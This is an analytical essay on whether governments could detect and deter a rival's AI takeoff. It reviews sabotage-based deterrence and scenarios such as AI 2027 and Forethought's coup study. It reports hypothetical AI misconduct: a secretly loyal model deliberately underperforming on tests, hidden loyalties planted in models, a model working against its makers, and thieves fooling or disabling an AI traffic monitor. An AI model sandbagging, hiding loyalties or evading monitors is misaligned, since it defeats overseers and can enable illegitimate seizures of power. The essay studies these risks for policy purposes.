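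How long it takes to act depends on who is acting. The US government has already used export controls to take Anthropic models off the market, so it could interrupt an American company's work quickly. A foreign government would have to negotiate, speed up its own developers or interfere with the leader's project, all of which take preparation. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outrun normal policymaking, so governments should write their plans beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in.

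### Why an ambiguous sign may change nothing

Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 5% chance that research at a foreign developer has taken off. It then learns that the developer has cut its customers' usage limits, perhaps to free chips for research. The service would expect such a cut 60% of the time if research had taken off, and 30% of the time if it hadn't, because popular products often run short of chips anyway.

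Out of 1,000 such situations, 50 would be takeoffs and 950 would be ordinary. The cut would occur in 30 of the takeoffs and 285 of the ordinary situations. Only 30 of the 315 cuts would therefore come with a takeoff, so the service should raise its estimate from 5% to 9.5% when it sees one. Even if the report is accurate and the analysis faultless, it will tell a minister that a takeoff is probably not under way.

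Each further independent sign of the same quality doubles the odds of a takeoff. The estimated probability is 46% after four signs and 63% after five. If one sign arrives every month, the service needs five months to conclude that a takeoff is more likely than not. By then the lead has grown by five months at m = 2 and by 45 months at m = 10.

A more reliable sign would save most of that time. If a sign appeared in 60% of takeoffs but only 1% of ordinary cases, seeing it once would raise the estimated probability of a takeoff from 5% to 76%. Radioactive dust was a similarly reliable sign of a nuclear test. For AI, the closest equivalent would probably be a company's own research records, checked by someone the foreign government trusted.

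### Deterring a takeoff with threats of sabotage

A government that can't count on responding in time to a rival's AI lead might try to discourage the rival from seeking one. The best-known proposal of this kind comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would tolerate a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI.

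States would therefore sabotage the project. They might start by covertly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers. A state that expected this would have less reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Their main example of an activity worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to tell each other which steps would provoke which responses, develop ways to verify what the other side is doing, and build data centers far from cities.

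The name recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, but nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the difference in a simple model. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of acting at all. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

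V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If I = 1 and D = 100, the prize has to be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of working, and 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. A secure retaliatory force makes attack pointless by lowering that chance. In the model's race to build AI as capable as people, the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser can't retaliate. Waiting doesn't protect the loser either, because it also suffers if the winner's AI escapes control. The threat of sabotage therefore has to replace the threat of retaliation. Sabotage works only before the project succeeds, so deterrence depends on how well each side can observe the other.

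### Objections to the red line

In the AI Frontiers essay on deterrence, Arnold raises four problems with monitoring a rival's AI development. States would rely too much on tracking chips, computing power and data centers, which provides little evidence of new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data. Progress could come in bursts too quick for spies or inspectors to follow. Development is also spread across many organizations, including at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites. Finally, spying on a rival can itself cause a crisis.

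The evidence from satellites and permits supports the first objection, and the 40-day margin at m = 10 supports the second. The spread of laboratories may matter less in a software takeoff, because one would most likely start at a company with very good models and a great many chips, and foreign intelligence services could list those companies today. They still might not know whether research at any of them had taken off.

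The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about smarter-than-human AI, tests the proposal more systematically. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, draws seven conditions for successful deterrence from the literature on the subject:

| Condition | How MAIM does, according to MIRI |
|---|---|
| Nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Poorly, because automated research may be very close to superintelligence |
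| Others can monitor the line | Poorly, because foreign governments have to judge capabilities from a distance |
| States can explain the line clearly | Poorly, because AI improves gradually and in many areas at once |
| The threatening state is able to carry out its threat | Doubtful, because sabotage would probably only delay a project |
| It is willing to | Doubtful for open attacks, though starting with small ones may help |
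| The threatened loss outweighs the gain | Doubtful, because the gain might be world dominance |
| The other side weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

MIRI considers the red line the main weakness. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many decision makers already regard AI self-improvement as a red line, but it is hard to say when a company crosses it. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, even if nobody meant it to. MIRI compares the problem to "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that show how this might look. AI completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Full automation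 is the limit of that process, and there may be no particular day when a company reaches it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state that threatens to attack whenever a rival crosses the line needs inspections to see the crossing. The state could threaten something else to get inspections, such as targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be blackmail and other states would resist it.

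MIRI's point about delay becomes more serious as m rises. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if someone tampers with a run. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it might have reached. If sabotage stops the leader completely for three months while the rival continues at the ordinary pace, a 9-month gap at m = 2 falls to 6 months, and the leader needs another three months to restore it. At m = 10, the gap falls from 57 months to 54, and the leader restores it in ten days. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it.

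Rehman doubts that either side's intelligence agencies could tell when a self-improving loop had properly begun. Aircraft could detect an atomic explosion by sampling the air, but Rehman expects no comparable test for the first superintelligence. People might accept only gradually that it had arrived, particularly if the AI didn't match their idea of what intelligence looks like.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, agrees that there is no obvious point at which to attack. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

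But Mazarr is less worried about missing the moment, because there may not be one. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, with no single step giving a country control over the rest. This is persuasive as long as m stays near 2, but less so if the pace keeps rising, because small steps can then follow one another very quickly. In the example from Chan and colleagues' figures, the lead grows by about one month in the first eight months and by nearly eight months in the last month or so.

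### What the defense of the proposal answers

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to most of these critics. They have a good answer to those who judge MAIM by the rules of nuclear deterrence. For example, Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a victim might not know who attacked it. That would matter if deterrence depended on the victim retaliating, but a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it couldn't identify the saboteur.

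Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and military cyber units prepare ways to disrupt it, so neither would need a president to believe in superintelligence before starting work. A president or party leader would still have to approve a serious attack, and disbelief would cause the longest delay at that step.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken escalation, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would be dangerous with or without their proposal. This is a fair defense against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't help a government decide when to carry out its threat.

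A rival can respond to a recursion only in the time left after noticing it. The argument that rivals would have plenty of time is based on the full period that most projections give a recursion to produce superintelligence, which is months to years. If a recursion took twelve months and the rival needed nine to recognize it, three would be left for persuading leaders and organizing a response. If it took six months, the response would come too late.

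Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no country has tested them by taking down the power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks because everyone would know if the grid went down. Only the American response would be uncertain, and that uncertainty can frighten an adversary. With automated research, a rival might not know that anything had happened, and uncertainty about whether there has been an offense mostly confuses the state that has to punish it.

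They come closest to meeting MIRI's circularity objection with gradual escalation. A state that suspects a recursion could start with minor interference and demands for information. If the rival refused to answer and went on fortifying its data centers, that would be "ample confirmation" of hostile intentions. Small steps do limit the harm if the suspicion is wrong. But refusal is a poor test of intentions, because a company that only wanted to protect its model weights from theft, at RAND's fifth level of security, would also fortify its data centers and turn inspectors away.

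MIRI would move the red line to something outsiders can see, such as chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. States could monitor that much more easily, but a software takeoff needs no new chips, so the limit would have to be in force before any company had enough chips for one. Governments would then be asking companies to give up useful AI long before anyone could show that it was dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that recursion may be too late a line, and hope that inspections would make earlier ones enforceable. The two sides therefore roughly agree on what deterrence would need, but none of it exists yet.

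### Missing a real lead, or attacking an imaginary one

A government that waits for certainty may let a rival become too strong to stop, but if it acts on suspicion, it may attack a country that was doing nothing unusual. Arnold suggests, for example, that American spies might miss a powerful new model design in China, or might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead.

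How sure a government should be before acting depends on how bad it thinks each mistake would be. If F is the harm from acting on a false alarm and M is the harm from missing a real lead, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real lead is above

F / (F + M)

If a mistaken attack would be nine times as bad as a missed lead, the government should wait until it is 90% sure that its rival has a lead, but 10% is enough if a missed lead would be nine times as bad as a mistaken attack. In the earlier example, two ambiguous signs raise the estimate to 17%. A government that regards a rival's superintelligence as the end of its independence could therefore attack at that point, knowing there was an 83% chance it was wrong.

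Arnold describes how this could escalate. Each side fears the other will attack if it believes a breakthrough is close, so each has a reason to attack first, and each knows the other is thinking the same way. According to Rendall and colleagues, even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

By the same formula, less harmful responses require less evidence. If a mistaken step would do a twentieth as much harm as a missed lead, it is worth taking if the probability of a lead is above about 5%. Asking the rival for an explanation, assigning more analysts or giving domestic researchers more chips would meet that standard after a single ambiguous sign. A government that separates these steps from the decision to attack could begin responding months earlier.

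Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would normally go to war over the other's AI program, because both have nuclear weapons and training a model looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Better detection would therefore prevent some wars by clearing up false alarms, but it might cause others by removing the doubt that might have kept a government from attacking over a real lead.

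In the late 1950s, some American forecasters predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs ended this false alarm in 1961 by showing that it had very few. Missiles are large enough to count in photographs, but a government that wrongly believed a rival's AI research had taken off would have no comparable photographs to correct it. The rival might be unable to prove otherwise without showing inspectors how its models worked.

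Some strategists would prefer to make an attack less useful. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to strike each other's AI projects, and that the United States harden and disperse its own AI infrastructure and conceal parts of it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the country's AI industry more resilient. A state that could survive an attack would have less reason to strike first. But concealed and scattered data centers would be harder for a worried rival to count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, a rival that still wanted to stop one would have only missiles left.

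## What published takeoff scenarios assume about secrecy

A government that wants to plan for a takeoff has no earlier one to study, so it has to rely partly on published scenarios. These scenarios include assumptions about who would find out about a growing lead, how, and how soon. Some of these assumptions are based on estimates that we can now compare with the events of 2026, while others mainly serve the plot.

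### Whether anyone would notice the frontrunner

In 2008, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one small project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to redesign itself might go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful in weeks or even hours. On that view, the leaders could be a handful of people with the right idea, who would hardly need to hide because nobody would have a reason to watch them. Hanson thought progress came from many small improvements that organizations buy, copy and leak, so a project that kept to itself would fall behind those that shared.

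In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether intelligence agencies would see a takeoff coming. He thought they weren't looking hard because hardly anyone believed superintelligence was close, and he expected them to look harder once respected scientists believed it. If they wanted to track only the leader, they could watch the few best-funded projects. But he also thought AI research would be hard to monitor because it needed only a personal computer, and that in a takeoff lasting hours or days, people might not notice anything unusual until it was too late.

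Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone built a very powerful AI, somebody would have built a slightly worse one that was already changing the economy. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled over a one-year period. His argument supports gradual progress more than visible progress, because a company can improve its models in small steps without disclosing them. Outsiders would see the steps only if developers sold the weaker systems, as Christiano expected them to.

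In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expected companies to build clusters that no one could miss, and automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He warned that security at the laboratories was so weak that key methods could leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the American public learns too little about the work.

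### Secret at home, known in Beijing

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argues most directly that a takeoff would begin in secret. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that when a company builds the first AI that matches the best people at every mental task, only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff will know. He guesses that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after they have it. He expects them to wait longer with this one, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors, and enemies who want to shut them down. Automation would help them keep the secret, since fewer people would need to know.

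Kokotajlo makes an exception for the White House. If the company hid the project from the president and an employee then spoke up, the president might stop the project. But a president who already knew about it would see the employee as a traitor. So even leaders who cared only about their own power would want the White House on their side.

Kokotajlo also expects China to find out, whether or not the American public does. He relies on the Manhattan Project, which officials hid from Congress but not from Stalin. This single case shows that a government can keep a secret at home while failing to keep it from a rival, but Soviet agents had already got inside Los Alamos, and we can't infer from the analogy how well placed China's agents are. Kokotajlo allows that secrecy could also fail if the AI had to learn from millions of customers, because the company couldn't conceal it. This is close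 to Reed's argument that AI needs practice in the outside world.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is about executives or officials who use AI to seize power, assumes the tightest secrecy. Once AI does all the research, a small group could develop better models without involving anyone else. They could also tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it. In one invented example, the US government puts all leading AI work under a single director in 2030. The director replaces the staff with obedient AI systems and has them build a hidden loyalty into every later model. Outside testers don't find it, and nobody sees any sign of the plot until military robots surround the White House.

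The example depends on the testers being far behind. Forethought acknowledges that methods for detecting hidden loyalties will improve too, and that auditors are most likely to fail if their AI is weaker than the leader's or they can't examine the model's internals and training data. Secrecy therefore protects a large lead much better than a new one.

### Who knows what in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a takeoff month by month in *AI 2027* and admit that much of it is guesswork. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using a model that seems to be working against its makers.

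OpenBrain's enormous data centers are easy to see in the story. Its stock of chips grows nearly sevenfold, from 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to about 17 million in August 2027. By then it has twice as many as China, whose main site holds 5 million, or 60% of the country's total. The acceleration doesn't depend on this growth, however. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume no increase in training compute when they estimate how long the takeoff would last. Their median is about a year from an AI that outperforms the best human programmers to superintelligence. The same transition takes nine months in the story, which gives outsiders a little less time to notice.

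What outsiders in the story don't know is how good the newest model is:

| Model | OpenBrain has it | US government learns | China learns | Public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Late 2025, from company assurances | By mid-2026, when it considers stealing the model | Early 2026, on release |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | January, about 50 officials; wider presentation in February | January, from spies; steals the weights in February | No date given |
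| Agent-3 | March 2027 | By May, in a briefing for the president | By August, from its last spy | July, with the release of a smaller version |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | By October | Its plans by August, from the same spy | October, from a leaked memo |
| Agent-5 (first ending) | November 2027 | November | No date given | By December; can use it by mid-2028 |
| Safer-4 (second ending) | April 2028 | April | No date given | May 2028, from the president |

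China knows about Agent-2 from the start and about Agent-4 before it exists. America's allies learn much less. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment, the same gap that New York's RAISE Act leaves in what companies have to publish. So the British government is still uninformed in May 2027. It gets useful information and limited access to Agent-3 only in August, when the White House wants the goodwill of its closest intelligence allies.

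The delays are short, but OpenBrain makes more than a year of ordinary algorithmic progress during each one because AI speeds up its research. The public waits about four months for a version of Agent-3. OpenBrain's algorithms are improving at least four times as fast as they would without AI, so it makes 16 months or more of ordinary progress in that time. The public learns of Agent-4 after only about a month, but algorithms are then improving about 50 times as fast, so that month equals roughly four years of ordinary progress. DeepCent is only two months behind in August, but the gap in ability is widening because AI speeds up its research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain.

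### The theft

In AI 2027, China steals the Agent-2 weights by copying 4% of the file from each of 25 servers at once. The thieves get in with an insider's credentials and keep each server's transfer rate below one gigabyte a second so that the traffic doesn't stand out. Each piece is about 100 gigabytes and leaves in under five minutes. If all the servers sent their pieces together, they would use between 8% and 25% of the data center's outgoing capacity.

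Kokotajlo and colleagues give the model five trillion parameters at half precision and a file size of 2.5 terabytes. Half precision normally takes two bytes per parameter, so the file should be ten terabytes. At the same transfer rate, each piece of the larger file would take under 20 minutes to copy out, so the mistake doesn't affect the plot.

The story is less convincing about how quickly the US government finds out. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic spots the transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. But in an appendix, the thieves either fool the live monitoring or switch it off. Both accounts can be true only if the thieves missed one of the monitors.

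In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the story, Dean (2025) expects the US government to learn of such a theft within a month. The forecast is based on a workshop poll in which ten people put the chance at 46.9%, which Dean raised slightly because officials are closely involved by that point in the story. The evidence therefore supports about even odds of discovery within four weeks, whereas in the story the theft is discovered almost at once.

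Much of the later plot depends on that alarm. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. Later, to protect Agent-3, the company closes many of its fast connections to the outside, so copying the weights the same way would take more than three months. If nobody had noticed the first theft, China might have returned to steal Agent-3 in the spring, and DeepCent would have stayed much closer to OpenBrain.

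### The last spy and the leak

After the theft, China depends on people who pass on methods. This part of the story has better support. RAND notes that a company can keep its weights on secured servers, but that its algorithmic insights also exist in code, documents, messages and its employees' heads. Dean estimates that a spy would need to get out about a kilobyte a month to steal the most useful secrets, compared with two terabytes for the weights. (Dean calls this a million times less, but it is two billion.)

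The story is inconsistent about the number of spies. The main text has "legions" of them, while a note has several. Dean's table lists 20 compromised employees among the 2,000 with access to the best secrets in December 2026, three among 300 in April 2027, and one among 200 that August. The government then wiretaps OpenBrain's staff and catches the last spy, after which China can no longer see what the company is doing.

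That is too simple. If each of the 100 people who still have access in December were as likely to be compromised as each of the 200 was in August, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 39%. The wiretaps could lower that chance, but Dean's table lists the secrets as safe from even the most capable states by December 2027, while the forecast in the accompanying text is 2028.

OpenBrain's American competitors learn surprisingly little about its work. In May its employees still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its secrets are simple enough to explain in conversation. Yet in July those companies release models that only approach what OpenBrain had in January. A spy passes the same ideas to Beijing, but they don't seem to help American companies whose employees live with OpenBrain's. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain why. If gossip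 spread ideas as well in the story as it seems to in Silicon Valley, OpenBrain's lead over other American companies would probably be smaller.

The public learns of Agent-4 when a whistleblower gives *The New York Times* a memo describing signs that the model is working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up the committee whose vote determines which of the two endings follows. OpenBrain had tried to prevent this kind of leak in May by pushing out staff who sympathized with AI safety. Dean estimates the number of spies at several dates but does not estimate the number of whistleblowers.

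A leak within about a month is believable, since Mythos Preview became public by accident 30 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. But a December leak of the memo would be about as believable, and by then OpenBrain would already have Agent-5.

### The scenarios side by side

In *AI 2040*, the main scenario of 2026, the AI Futures Project recommends a policy instead of predicting what will happen without one. If the inspections and published research it proposes worked as planned, hardly any lead could stay hidden. *AI 2040* relies on an estimate that inspectors would find about 98.5% of existing chips, much as *AI 2027* relies on the theft being detected quickly.

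| Scenario | Who leads | How fast the lead grows | Does it need new compute? | Who learns of it, how and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A small team | In weeks or hours | Hardly any | Perhaps nobody in time |
| Hanson, 2008 | No single project for long | Slowly, because ideas spread | Growth across the economy | Competitors, by trading and copying, all along |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Probably a well-funded project | In hours, months or decades | Perhaps not | Intelligence agencies, if they are already watching |
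| Christiano, 2018 | Several competitors | Over years | Not the main issue | Almost everyone, through products and economic growth, years ahead |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | An American company, then the government | A decade of algorithmic progress in a year | Builds a lot, but research speeds up on existing chips | China through theft, within two years; Washington before it takes over |
| Kokotajlo's essay, 2025 | A company with White House support | Rapidly, with no figure given | Not specified | The president early; China through spies; the public after many months |
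| *AI 2027*, 2025 | OpenBrain | Algorithms improve 4 times as fast in March 2027 and 50 times in September | Builds a lot, but the takeoff doesn't depend on it | China through spies, often before the public; the public through releases and a leak |
| Forethought, 2025 | A few executives or officials | Soon far ahead of everyone | Can buy chips to extend the lead | Perhaps nobody before the coup |
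| *AI 2040*, 2026 | Nobody by much, if the plan works | Slowly, under an agreement | New chips are under joint control | Both governments through inspections; everyone through published research |

### Hardware and pace against the events of 2026

The scenario of a small hidden team has held up worst. Every company near the frontier in 2026 uses data centers that cost billions of dollars, and information about many of them is public. Bostrom's advice to watch the best-funded projects has held up much better than his remark about personal computers.

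Aschenbrenner's hardware forecast was good. He expected the largest cluster in about 2026 to have a million H100-equivalents and use a gigawatt. Colossus 2 had 1.475 million in November, at 1.246 gigawatts.

In *AI 2027*, China begins merging its AI companies' work in mid-2026 and gathers their chips beside the Tianwan nuclear plant, with 2 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts in use by February 2027. One of the largest sites Epoch AI has found in China, a Ulanqab site that may belong to ByteDance, is listed at about a sixteenth the size of the Tianwan site. The gigawatt data center that Z.ai reportedly started up might be larger than the one in Ulanqab, but nobody has given its location. A 2-gigawatt campus would be one of the easiest AI projects to photograph, so the failure to find one is quite strong evidence against this part of the story.

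*AI 2027* slightly underestimated how quickly AI research would speed up. In the scenario, algorithms improve four times as fast in March 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate with overall progress at about twice the old pace. METR found that Anthropic had probably reached that overall pace by October 2026. By Cotra's arithmetic, this required algorithms to improve only two to three times as fast, and OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, passes twice the old rate of algorithmic improvement in December 2026. Anthropic was therefore two to five months ahead of the scenario, which fits Mowshowitz's "several months". Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain has an AI better than any human AI researcher in August 2027.

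By then, the scenario's own team had become more cautious. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. An important reason was that the team now expected less help from AI before that point. METR's finding at Anthropic, less than a year later, suggests that their first estimate of that help was closer than the revised one. The finding doesn't confirm the rest of the timeline, because nobody knows whether the pace will keep rising, and people still dispute how much of the change AI caused.

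Christiano has been right so far that progress would be gradual. Anthropic's models improved faster over many months, and most of the speedup was visible in public scores. But Christiano's signal, a doubling of world output in four years, would require growth of 19% a year, and nothing like that has happened. Someone waiting for that signal would have missed a doubling in the pace of research at a leading company.

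### How outsiders actually found out

In the scenarios, outsiders learn about a lead from spies, leaks, product releases or a disaster. In 2026, however, the most important news came from disclosures the companies had agreed to. Anthropic gave METR access and warned investors in a securities filing, and OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss. In *AI 2027*, outside evaluators get a reduced version of Agent-3 a week before its release, and nobody measures how fast the company is progressing.

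A company that wants investors, customers or an agreement on safety has reasons to reveal some of its progress, and most of the authors gave these reasons too little weight. Kokotajlo came closest, though he presented disclosure as something to hope for. In his AI Futures Project essay, he asks companies to publish their best internal scores and to let at least ten thousand outside researchers work with their internal models. METR's chart of Anthropic's unreleased models is a small step towards publishing internal scores, but METR's small team didn't get to use those models.

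Kokotajlo's estimate of three to nine months of secrecy was too long for the models themselves. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, and OpenAI revealed its Navier–Stokes model within 11 days of starting to train it. But the accelerations at both companies took nine months to a year to become clear. In 2026 outsiders often knew that a stronger model existed but were slow to learn how fast the next ones were coming, whereas people who write about secret AI usually imagine that the model itself is hidden.

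The US government became involved sooner than in *AI 2027*. In Alexander's summary of the story, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, the government takes notice in early 2027, possibly because of AI's potential in cyberwarfare. In reality, it had already put two Anthropic models under export controls in June 2026, and its voluntary tests before release also focus on cyberattacks. So *AI 2027* was probably right about the reason and at least half a year too late on the date. The scenario's claim that the president knows about internal models in detail is harder to check, because the government hasn't published what it asks the companies.

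The campaigns that American agencies described in 2026 copied models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. This doesn't happen in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, where China steals weights and methods. Copying through accounts would have been little use against Agent-2, which OpenBrain didn't sell. Chinese intelligence may also have been stealing methods all along, as Aschenbrenner feared, but we can't tell from the public cases how much it got.

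Forethought noted in April 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. That is still largely true, because the summaries California requires about internal models are confidential. Forethought also expected the number of leading projects to shrink, which has not happened yet. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were still publishing some of the same results within days of each other. While competitors are this close, no company's AI is likely to be far more capable than the tools auditors could use to examine it, so a secretly loyal model would be harder to hide than in Forethought's example.

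The scenarios place their most dangerous secrets in a period when research moves ten or fifty times as fast and only a few people can follow it, and nobody has yet tested what happens under those conditions. The theft of Agent-2 is also still in the future, as the story dates it to February 2027. If a real theft took place that month, we might not know by the spring, because Dean's ten workshop participants thought it slightly more likely than not that even the US government would take more than a month to find out.
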